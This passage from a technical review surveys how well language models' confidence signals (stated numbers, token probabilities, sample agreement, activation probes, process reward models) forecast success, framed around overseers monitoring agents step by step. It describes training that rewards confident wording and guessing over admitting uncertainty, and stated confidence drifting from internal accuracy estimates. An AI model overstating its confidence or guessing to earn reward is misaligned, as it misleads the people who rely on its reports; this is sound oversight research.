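| StrategyQA | 2,229 | 84% | −0.569 | −0.425 | −0.436 |
| HotpotQA | 1,529 | 58% | −2.642 | −0.677 | −0.679 |
| Tau2-Bench | 201 | 44% | −6.351 | −0.679 | −0.687 |

On Tau2-Bench, the set of conversations mentioned earlier, recalibration improved the log score by 5.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) but changed AUROC by only −0.010. Recalibration mapped stated values of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47, so success was slightly less likely than not even when the model's stated confidence was 1.00. AUROC changed only because Raghu and colleagues fitted one map to each half of the runs and applied it to the other half. In a separate check, they kept the ranking fixed, and the log score still varied by 5.7 nats.

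The size of the gap depends heavily on how Raghu and colleagues avoided infinite losses. They replaced a stated confidence of 1 with 0.999999, so each such forecast in a failed run scored −13.8. If they had used 0.99, it would have scored −4.6. The Brier loss, which is always finite, leads to the same conclusion. It fell from 0.543 to 0.243, compared with 0.247 for the base rate.

After recalibration, the forecasts were barely better than always predicting the base rate. The largest lead was 0.011, on StrategyQA. The comparison slightly favours the base rate, because it is calculated from the same runs it is scored on. Gemma's stated confidence had mostly been on the wrong scale, and even after the scale was fixed, it did little to distinguish runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. This is one model in one set-up, so others may do better.

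### Runs that never finish

The figures above leave out runs without a final result, which can be a large and unusual group. Raghu and colleagues ran Gemma on 500 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a limit of 30 steps. Of these runs, 163 finished, 145 reached the limit, and 192 ended because the program couldn't read the model's output. Raghu and colleagues excluded those 192 because malformed output is itself a sign that the agent is struggling. Of the remaining 308 runs, 47% had no outcome. The finished runs took about 10 steps on average, which suggests that the unfinished tasks were harder, but the model's average confidence was nearly the same for finished and unfinished runs.

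To score an unfinished run properly, one needs the chance q that it would have succeeded if it had continued. Each forecast F then gets the average of its two possible scores:

q S(F, 1) + (1 − q) S(F, 0)

This keeps the score strictly proper for the steps that took place if the limit is fixed in advance and stopping at it reveals nothing further about the outcome. It doesn't cover cases where a monitor stops runs because they look likely to fail, or where an overseer learns the outcome only for steps selected for audit.

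When q is unknown, Raghu and colleagues set it to zero, which counts every unfinished run as a failure. On WebShop, this raised the average log score of the recalibrated confidence by 0.159 nats, from −0.816 to −0.657. The score rose without any improvement in the forecasts, because they averaged 0.38 and low forecasts score well when all the added runs count as failures. The constant base-rate forecast gained slightly more, 0.162, so the model's lead over it shrank from 0.012 to 0.009. Another confidence measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, averaged 0.70 after recalibration, and its score fell by 2.07.

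Setting q to zero can make a score too high or too low. Suppose an unfinished run would have succeeded. A forecast of 0.38 should score ln 0.38 = −0.97 but gets ln 0.62 = −0.48. A forecast of 0.95 should score −0.05 but gets −3.00. In such cases, the rule raises the scores of forecasts below 0.5 and lowers the scores of those above it. Counting unobserved successes as failures also lowers the forecast with the best expected score, here to the chance of succeeding within the limit.

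Raghu and colleagues measured the resulting error on HotpotQA by taking 100 runs that had stopped at the seven-step limit and continuing each one up to ten times. This gave usable results for 87 runs, with an average success rate of 24%. About two thirds never succeeded, but 23% succeeded more than half the time. Using these rates instead of zero lowered the score of the recalibrated confidence from −0.469 to −0.574 and raised the score of the stated confidence from −1.925 to −1.287, so the pessimistic rule had overstated the first and understated the second. Avoiding these errors requires extra rollouts or a separate model that predicts q, and many real tasks can't be restarted from the middle.

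### Process reward models as success forecasters

Developers often read a process reward model's score as the chance that a solution will end in the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested that reading with rollouts in *Know What You Don't Know*. They used 500 problems from the MATH collection and 60 harder ones from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each of six language models, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters, wrote eight solutions per problem, then continued eight times from every intermediate step. They compared the share of continuations that reached the right answer with the process reward model's score at that step.

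The scores were much too high. For the main process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH and from 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME. Its scores were worst for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, where the mean squared error was 0.414 and overestimates made up 0.402 of that. Noise from using only eight rollouts can add at most about 0.03 to this error. Fine-tuning the process reward model on rollouts from other problems reduced the ECE in this case from 0.51 to 0.07.

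Park and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the fact that a process reward model's input doesn't identify which model will continue the solution, so a partial solution gets the same score whether the model finishing it usually succeeds or fails. On MATH, the overestimates were indeed largest for the weakest model. On AIME the pattern is less clear, since the weakest model had the lowest ECE but the highest error when every bin counted equally.

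Part of the measured error also comes from a mismatch between confidence that a step is valid and confidence that the solver will reach the right answer. The training labels for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues released, marked where solutions first went wrong. A valid first step on an AIME problem deserves a high score by that standard, even if the model solving the problem will fail nine times in ten. The mismatch probably doesn't explain all of the error, because Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained on rollout labels, showed a similar tendency. However, those labels came from other models' rollouts, so Math-Shepherd too had learned about solvers other than the one it was scoring.

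Results in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* fit this explanation. The judge stated the chance that a step was correct, and its ECE against labels of step correctness was only 0.073 before any correction. By contrast, a reward model was trained on 26 million comparisons between answers, and its scores, when read as probabilities, predicted 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47.

Scores that are too high can still rank solutions well. When Park and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to pick the best of 64 solutions on MATH, every model's accuracy improved. ReasonEval, a third process reward model, was better calibrated from the start but worse at picking solutions. When it was used, one DeepSeek-distilled model's accuracy fell from 67% for a single attempt to 53%.

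The inflated scores do harm when a system uses them as probabilities. If each attempt succeeds with chance p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. That is 44 attempts for p = 0.1 but 2 for p = 0.9. Park and colleagues used this formula to set the number of attempts on MATH problems, up to 64. With the original scores, the formula allowed about one attempt per problem, and the weakest model got 23% right, compared with 48% when it always made 64 attempts. With corrected scores, the same model used 64% of the full 64-attempt budget and got 46% right.

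## Ways of getting a confidence number for each step

A process reward model scores another model's steps, but a confidence number can also come from the model doing the work. An overseer can get one in four ways: ask the model for a number, read the probabilities it assigned to its own words, run it many times and measure how much the runs agree, or train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activity inside the network.

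| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | A request in the prompt | A percentage, a phrase or "I don't know" | A few extra words per step | Depends on how one asks, and is usually too high |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each word the model wrote | An average, a minimum or a measure of spread | Almost nothing, if the provider reveals them | Reflects wording as well as truth |
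| Agreement | Several solutions to the same problem | The share with the same answer or step | Often 8 to 20 times the work | A repeated mistake looks certain |
| Probe | The network's internal activations | A probability from the classifier | Little once trained, but needs labelled examples and access to the network | Only learns what its labels teach it |

### Asking for a number after every step

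Theron's prompt tells the model to number its steps and to write two lines after each one:

```
Step 3: (reasoning)
[Step confidence: 95%]
[On-track: 90%]
```

The prompt defines the first number as confidence that this step, "taken on its own", is correct, and the second as confidence that all the steps so far are correct. "Taken on its own" doesn't make clear whether the model should assume that the earlier steps are right. A prompt meant to get step confidence should state that assumption. Theron also discarded between 7% and 17% of solutions, depending on the model, because they broke the required format.

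The confidence numbers hardly changed at steps with mistakes. In Llama-3.1-8B, on-track confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of first errors, compared with 4.1% of valid steps at the same depth. In the other three models, it fell that much at fewer than 2% of first errors. An overseer who waited for a 10-point drop would miss more than 90% of first errors. Stronger models may do better, since the largest of these four had 14.7 billion parameters and none was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

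Theron also tested whether a confidence number affects what the model writes next. The test cut off each faulty solution just after its first wrong step, inserted a value for both numbers, and let the model continue eight times. In one version, the prompt also told the model to re-examine earlier steps if its on-track confidence was below 50%. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer with 95% and with 10% inserted.

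| Model | After a wrong step: 95% → 10% | After a valid step: 95% → 10% | Share of alarms that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 21% |

Inserted doubt helped after a wrong step but did harm after a valid one. The last column shows what share of a separate checker's alarms must be correct for them to help overall, if the checker inserts 10% whenever it suspects an error. For Llama, a correct alarm raises the chance of a right answer by 15.9 points and a false alarm lowers it by 22.8, so more than 22.8/(15.9 + 22.8) = 59% of alarms must be correct. Phi-4's figure is the least certain, because it is based on 18 valid openings and the drop from 90.3% to 81.2% could be chance. False alarms also add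 up over a solution. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of valid steps, only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of solutions get through five valid steps without a false alarm.

Even without the instruction to re-examine, inserting 10% instead of 95% raised the success rate after wrong steps in all four models, by between 4 and 23 points. Asking a model for its confidence during a task can therefore change what it does next. A model that honestly reported 10% for a difficult but valid step might then abandon it. An overseer can avoid this by asking in a separate call and keeping the answer out of the text that the model continues from.

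### Early warnings in long tasks

Theron's problems needed only a few steps of mathematics. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer tasks, in which agents searched the web to answer difficult questions. They used three sets of questions and five open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. An agent could run searches or open pages up to 80 times, and it stated a confidence from 0 to 100 each time. Li and colleagues graded these numbers as success forecasts by comparing them with whether the final answer was right.

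At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities all had AUROCs of 0.60 or less, and at 90% of the way all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest one raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

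These figures would make a poor early warning. Flagging every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point caught 96% of failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, about two points above the failure rate for all runs. Applying the same rule at the end of the run caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs failed.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. They looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found them in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. Confidence in a line of search is weak evidence about the final answer if the agent later abandons that line. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. But steps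 after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent has more information, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of switching.

Results on coding tasks better support the explanation. Changes to files persist, so starting again is harder, and agents switched less often. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, the halfway AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 across the three models tested.

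An agent that judges its own progress well can still have a low AUROC halfway through. If most runs could still go either way, even a perfect forecaster would give them similar probabilities. The overconfidence is harder to excuse. Halfway through the search tasks, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, but ECE was still 0.34.

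Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using the confidence numbers. One paused the agent to reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The other waited for the final answer and, if confidence was below 90%, restarted the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models they tested and on all three question sets.

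### How the request changes the answer

The same model can seem cautious or certain depending on the form of the reply. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short stories about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue one, which the story doesn't settle. On questions like this, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words ("is" or "might be"), 27% of the time when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% of the time when it gave a score from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as certain.

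Part of this gap may come from the prompt, which asked for the score without first asking for an answer, so it was less clear what the score referred to. But an experiment on the model's internal features also found a difference between scores and words. Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 features that make words such as "might" more likely, and strengthened them threefold in the cases the model had got wrong. This corrected about 94% of the errors in words and 30 of the 82 errors in the "I don't know" version, but only 1 of the 241 errors in scores. On those score errors, the model had put 95% of its probability on the score 5, and strengthening the features had too little effect to change the score. These results come from one small model with its reasoning mode turned off, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other models.

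Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether different formats for reporting confidence rank answers in the same order. They asked five Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, to express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. Before the experiment, they set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. The correlations between the three pairs of formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

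The models' confidence numbers often conflicted with their choices to answer or pass. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and passing scored 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 2/3. The models gave a confidence number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed on 27% of those questions. Either the number or the choice must have been a poor indicator of p.

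A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and presented each of the four options in turn in a message labelled as either the model's or the user's. They then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. Averaged over six open-weight models, confidence was 18 percentage points higher for answers labelled as the model's own when the model gave a percentage, and 27 points higher when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". With percentages, the gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

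Since only one of the four options can be right, confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the options came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they came from the model. The model is overconfident in both cases, and its bias toward its own options makes this worse. Much of the remaining overconfidence comes from the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant.

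Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a simple remedy, showing the model its answer as if the user had written it. On MMLU this lowered average ECE by 0.18 for confidence given as percentages and 0.26 for confidence given in phrases. One prompt also said "your answer" and the other "the answer", so attributing the answer to the user may not account for the whole effect. Because the bias affected right and wrong answers alike, removing it probably corrects the scale of the numbers more than their ranking.

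An overseer could copy the solution up to step k into a new user message and ask whether step k is valid. Theron mentions a separate check of this kind as a control missing from the experiment on first errors. In Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tests, models rejected inferences they had used in their own proofs, which gives some reason to expect that a separate check would help.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

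A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to stand by an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know", a choice it hadn't been told about when it stated its confidence. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

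The gap doesn't prove much by itself, because it could appear even if confidence reflected only evidence about the truth. If the model answers whenever its confidence is above some threshold, confidence will predict the choice almost perfectly but predict the truth only as well as the evidence allows. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answer without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49).

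This argument works only if token probabilities contain most of the model's evidence about whether it is right. That is plausible for these four models, where token probabilities were the best predictor of correctness. It is less plausible for the four reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven available comparisons. Stated confidence is still somewhat useful in both groups, since models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. But high stated confidence in a step may mostly show that the model is going to build on that step.

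### Probabilities of the model's own words

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The usual way to turn these into a score for a step is to average the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote:

average log-probability = (1/G) Σₜ ln pₜ(yₜ)

where G is the number of tokens in the step and yₜ is the token at position t. Another measure is entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

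Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

where the sum runs over every possible token v.

Averaging token log-probabilities over a step can hide the one token that matters. Suppose the model gives nine of a step's ten tokens a probability of 0.99, and gives the tenth, a digit in the result, only 0.5. The average log-probability corresponds to 0.92 per token, which looks safe. The minimum, 0.5, gives a better warning, but a low minimum can also come from a harmless choice between two words.

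The probability a model gives a step depends on the step's wording as well as its content. "So x = 4" and "Hence x = 4" make the same claim, but the model divides probability between them. After a mistake, the most probable next line is often one that follows correctly from the mistake, and the model can give that line a high probability. Liu and colleagues tested such scores on individual steps with three models and three sets of questions. Across the nine combinations, AUROC ranged from 0.25 to 0.51 for a length-adjusted probability of the step and from 0.41 to 0.61 for entropy. At 0.25, a wrong step had the higher score in about three out of four comparisons with a right one.

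Token probabilities work better when the whole answer is a single token, as in multiple-choice questions, because the probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer. In the four models without reasoning that Kumaran tested, token probabilities had an AUROC for correctness between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 when the same models described their confidence in words. This advantage shrinks in reasoning models. Their reasoning has usually determined the answer before they write it, so the answer token can have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was shaky.

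In a method called P(True), the overseer asks the model whether a statement is true, then reads the probability the model assigned to the word "true" instead of the word it wrote. This gives a finer scale than a stated percentage, which models tend to put at 90 or above. P(True) showed the smallest own-answer bias on MMLU, though the average gap was still 16 points. For individual steps, it did little better than the other token measures, with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

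The calculation takes almost no extra compute, since the model computes these probabilities anyway. But it requires access to them, and Li and colleagues limited their study to open-weight models because closed ones don't provide the full probabilities.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Models choose each token partly at random, so running one again on the same problem can give a different solution. The share of runs that reach the same answer can serve as a confidence score. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates entropy over the groups. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, it is

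−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

and if all ten agree it is 0. Grouping by meaning solves the problem of competing wordings, at the price of ten runs instead of one.

Ghosh and colleagues compared agreement among ten samples, stated confidence, and a probe on the 842 questions for which they had all three. For stated confidence, they used the version the models gave in phrases, converted to probabilities and recalibrated. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly.

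| Source of confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement has the worst ECE but the best Brier score, and its resolution is twice that of stated confidence. Stated confidence has a low ECE because it stays close to the overall success rate, much like the base-rate forecaster in the earlier example.

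Agreement between runs has less of an advantage in long tasks. Li and colleagues calculated ten measures of agreement from eight runs per task for two of their models. Confidence stated at the final step of a single run was better than agreement on both sets of web-browsing questions, but worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Measuring agreement also requires finished runs, so it can't reveal a problem partway through a run.

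Using agreement to score a step is harder than using it to score an answer, because two correct solutions may put their steps in a different order or word them differently. Liu and colleagues' comparison with solutions that reached the right answer, which they call stepwise confidence attribution, handles this by matching steps by meaning. It samples 20 solutions to each problem. The simpler version then gives step j of solution i the score

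cᵢⱼ = average over correct solutions S of [ max over steps t′ in S of sim(tᵢⱼ, t′) ]

where tᵢⱼ is the step being scored and sim measures how similar two steps are in meaning. In words, it finds the closest match in each correct solution and averages the similarities. If nine correct solutions contain a close match (similarity 0.9) and one doesn't (0.2), the score is 0.83.

A second version also uses the structure of the solution. It turns each solution into a graph, with intermediate results as points and the operations that produced them as links, and finds the largest part that the graph shares with each correct solution. A small neural network learns to predict which steps belong to the shared part, and can then score a new solution without knowing the right answer. In the nine combinations of model and question set, its AUROC for steps was between 0.58 and 0.81, the best of all the methods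 in seven. The scores therefore rank steps usefully, but their ECE was between 0.18 and 0.41, so an overseer couldn't act on them directly as probabilities.

Liu and colleagues asked a model to retry questions it had answered wrongly. Showing it the confidence score of each step raised the share of successful corrections by up to 13.5%, compared with only telling it that the answer was wrong.

In normal use nobody knows the right answer in advance, so researchers can treat the most common answer as correct and compare with the solutions that reach it. When Liu and colleagues did this on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, AUROC stayed at 0.66 for Phi-4-reasoning but fell from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B. The solutions chosen by majority vote overlapped with the correct ones by about 80% for Phi-4-reasoning and about 28% for Llama.

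Repeated samples from one model aren't independent, because they share the same training and gaps in knowledge. If five independent solvers each had a 30% chance of error on a yes-or-no question, a majority would be wrong only 16% of the time, and the risk would approach zero with more solvers. But suppose a model misreads 30% of questions the same way every time and answers the rest correctly. Its samples will agree on every question and be wrong on 30% of them. Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats an answer, but no new evidence about whether that answer is right.

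### Probes on the model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers and gives a probability. The usual kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1:

probability = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

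Here a is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b using labeled examples, such as steps marked right or wrong. Scoring a step then takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the network's activations.

Probes can be very good at detecting errors. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four stages and replaced the answer to one stage with a wrong value, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without its reasoning mode. In all five cases, a probe distinguished text with a planted error from text without one with an AUROC above 0.98. The best measure based on token probabilities reached 0.69. The probes also detected kinds of error they hadn't been trained on, with an AUROC above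 0.91 when trained on four kinds and tested on the fifth.

None of this showed in what the models wrote. Outside reasoning mode they never hedged, and when the prompt required a confidence score, they almost always chose one at either end of the scale. Their error rate was about the same at both ends.

The same probes couldn't predict whether a planted error would spoil the final answer. Goel and colleagues counted a case as spoiled if the model got the problem wrong with the error in place but right without it. Among the problems with planted errors, the probes predicted this with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

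This result makes sense because the probes had learned to detect whether an error was present, and every case in the second test contained one. Even a perfect detector would score all of them near 1, which would give no basis for ranking them. In effect, the probes estimated on-track confidence, but the second test graded them as success forecasts. The test also had few cases, because the models solved at most 31% of the problems even without a planted error. A probe trained on final outcomes might do better.

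The high detection rate was measured on errors written by a program. A model's own mistakes may be harder to find, since whatever caused a mistake could also keep it from registering as one. Correcting the planted errors didn't help much. One remedy had the model write the earlier answer again when the probe raised an alarm. The probe then raised an alarm in only 32–39% of cases, down from at least 96%, but the models got no more of the final answers right.

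A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model's ten sampled answers would disagree. They compared each probe with a classifier based only on which words the question contained. At the earliest layer where the probes worked, 12 of 24 did no better than this classifier, including 9 of the 11 for factual questions. Such a probe may have learned which topics are hard, which is useful but gives no information about a particular step. On multi-step arithmetic, all four probes beat the word-based classifier.

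A model's activations also predict what it will do better than they predict whether it is right. Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations from just after it had answered. One predicted whether the model would later give the answer to a user or withhold it, with an AUROC of about 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of about 0.66, which was no better than combining the model's stated confidence with its token probabilities. The two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in activation space, so moving the activations along one direction hardly changes the other probe's output.

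The internal confidence signal influences behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured how Gemma 3 27B's activations differed between questions where it had high confidence and questions where it had low confidence. Shifting the activations along this difference toward high confidence made the model decline fewer questions, and shifting them toward low confidence made it decline more. They also found that stated confidence and token probabilities each capture only part of the confidence information in the activations.

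In three other open-weight models, the direction that tracks accuracy is likewise perpendicular to the one that tracks stated confidence, so the stated number can rise while the model's internal estimate of its accuracy stays the same. The mismatch gets worse when a model reasons through a problem and states its confidence in the same response, which is another reason to ask for confidence in a separate call. An overseer with access to the network could read the accuracy direction instead of asking the model for a number, although training that rewards a model for being believed might alter that direction too.

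## How ordinary training makes models sound more confident

After a language model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further to be useful. Two common kinds of further training can raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns to write answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like confident wording. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model earns a reward whenever its final answer passes an automatic check. A wrong guess is scored no worse than an admission of ignorance, so the model earns more reward on average by guessing.

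### What raters and reward models prefer

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the score it gives an answer and σ turns the difference into a probability, as in a probe. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. Anything raters favour can raise the score, even if it has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

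Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, looked for such preferences in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. An AI annotator marked which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers scored how well its marks matched the votes, from −1 to 1. Making more confident statements scored 0.10, and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. If every pair had differed in confidence, 0.10 would mean that voters chose the more confident answer 55% of the time. That is a mild preference, but factual correctness scored only 0.11. These are correlations, so voters may have liked something else about the confident answers.

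In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on reward models using pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test set. They added a random confidence score to the end of each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the high confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer had a high score and the better answer had a low one, the models rated the worse answer above the better one much more often than they did without scores.

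Newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. The table shows the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a newer version of RewardBench at the time.

| Question set | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer |
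|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC (school mathematics) | 0.7% | 26.5% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 2.4% | 46.3% |
| PlausibleQA (facts) | 8.3% | 66.8% |
| BigBench (mixed tasks) | 10.0% | 43.0% |

Across the five reward models, hedging the right answer reduced how often it beat a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. One model was an exception on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty by deleting a single direction from each model's activations, and average accuracy on the newer RewardBench stayed at 70.1%. The penalty for hedging is therefore largely separate from how the models score quality.

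With a reward model like this, a language model earns the most reward by never hedging. Suppose that dropping the hedge raises the reward by *a* when the answer is right and by *b* when it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected gain is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. When *a* and *b* are both positive, this gain is positive for every *p*, so the model does better without the hedge however uncertain it is. Hedging can increase the expected reward only if *b* is negative, meaning that the reward model scores wrong answers higher when they are hedged.

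Fein and colleagues didn't train language models against these reward models, but Leng and colleagues studied the effects of such training. They asked released models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training, but most were near the top afterwards. This happened both with a model trained against a reward model and with one trained directly on the preference pairs.

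The effect on calibration was less clear. When Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B themselves, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons. On GSM8K with written reasoning, for example, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%, so ECE improved because the model got more questions right. Its confidence still barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.51 before training and 0.52 after.

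Two further runs give better evidence that the reward model matters. Both used the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One used the ordinary reward model, and the other used a version that Leng and colleagues adjusted to reward high confidence scores on good answers and low scores on bad ones. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 77% in both runs, but ECE was 0.22 with the ordinary reward model and 0.12 with the adjusted one.

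### Why guessing pays under RLVR

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1 for answering and 0 for writing "I don't know". Guessing therefore earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. If wrong answers carried a penalty of c, guessing would earn a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above c/(1 + c), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9.

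Most benchmarks create the same incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. The incentive affects how often models decline to answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusal rates often collapse after RLVR, and that models with stronger RLVR training attempt far more factual questions.

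A model that guesses could still honestly add that it is only 10% sure, but its reward would be the same because the automatic check covers only the answer. The expected reward does depend on the probability with which the model outputs each answer. Suppose that for a group of questions the model, after reasoning, can tell only that option A has a 0.7 chance of being right and option B a 0.3 chance. If it chooses A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4q, the same as under the linear scoring rule, so it does best by always choosing A.

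At q = 0.7 the model is calibrated, since the answers it gives with probability 0.7 are right 70% of the time and those it gives with probability 0.3 are right 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 58%. Training that raises q to 1 increases accuracy to 70%, but it also makes the model overconfident, because its confidence rises to 100%.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, make a similar argument about a model that starts out calibrated. If it gives the right option a probability of 0.7, each reward for choosing that option pushes the probability higher. They didn't test this argument, and the models in their experiments were overconfident from the start. They sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models, and in at least 94% of the responses the model gave its chosen option a probability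 above 0.99. RLVR therefore had almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce.

Much of this near-certainty comes from the reasoning that precedes the answer. When Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for a different option, the model switched to that option in 92–100% of cases and again gave its answer a probability near 1.

They also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the right option directly. These are the results for the smallest model on CommonsenseQA.

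| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69% | 0.07 |
| RLVR | 74% | 0.24 |

Supervised fine-tuning had the lower ECE in all twelve combinations of model and question set. Its loss is −ln of the probability given to the right option, which is the log score, so fine-tuning replaced an improper scoring rule with a proper one. The change of rule may not explain the whole difference, because the fine-tuned models also answered without reasoning first.

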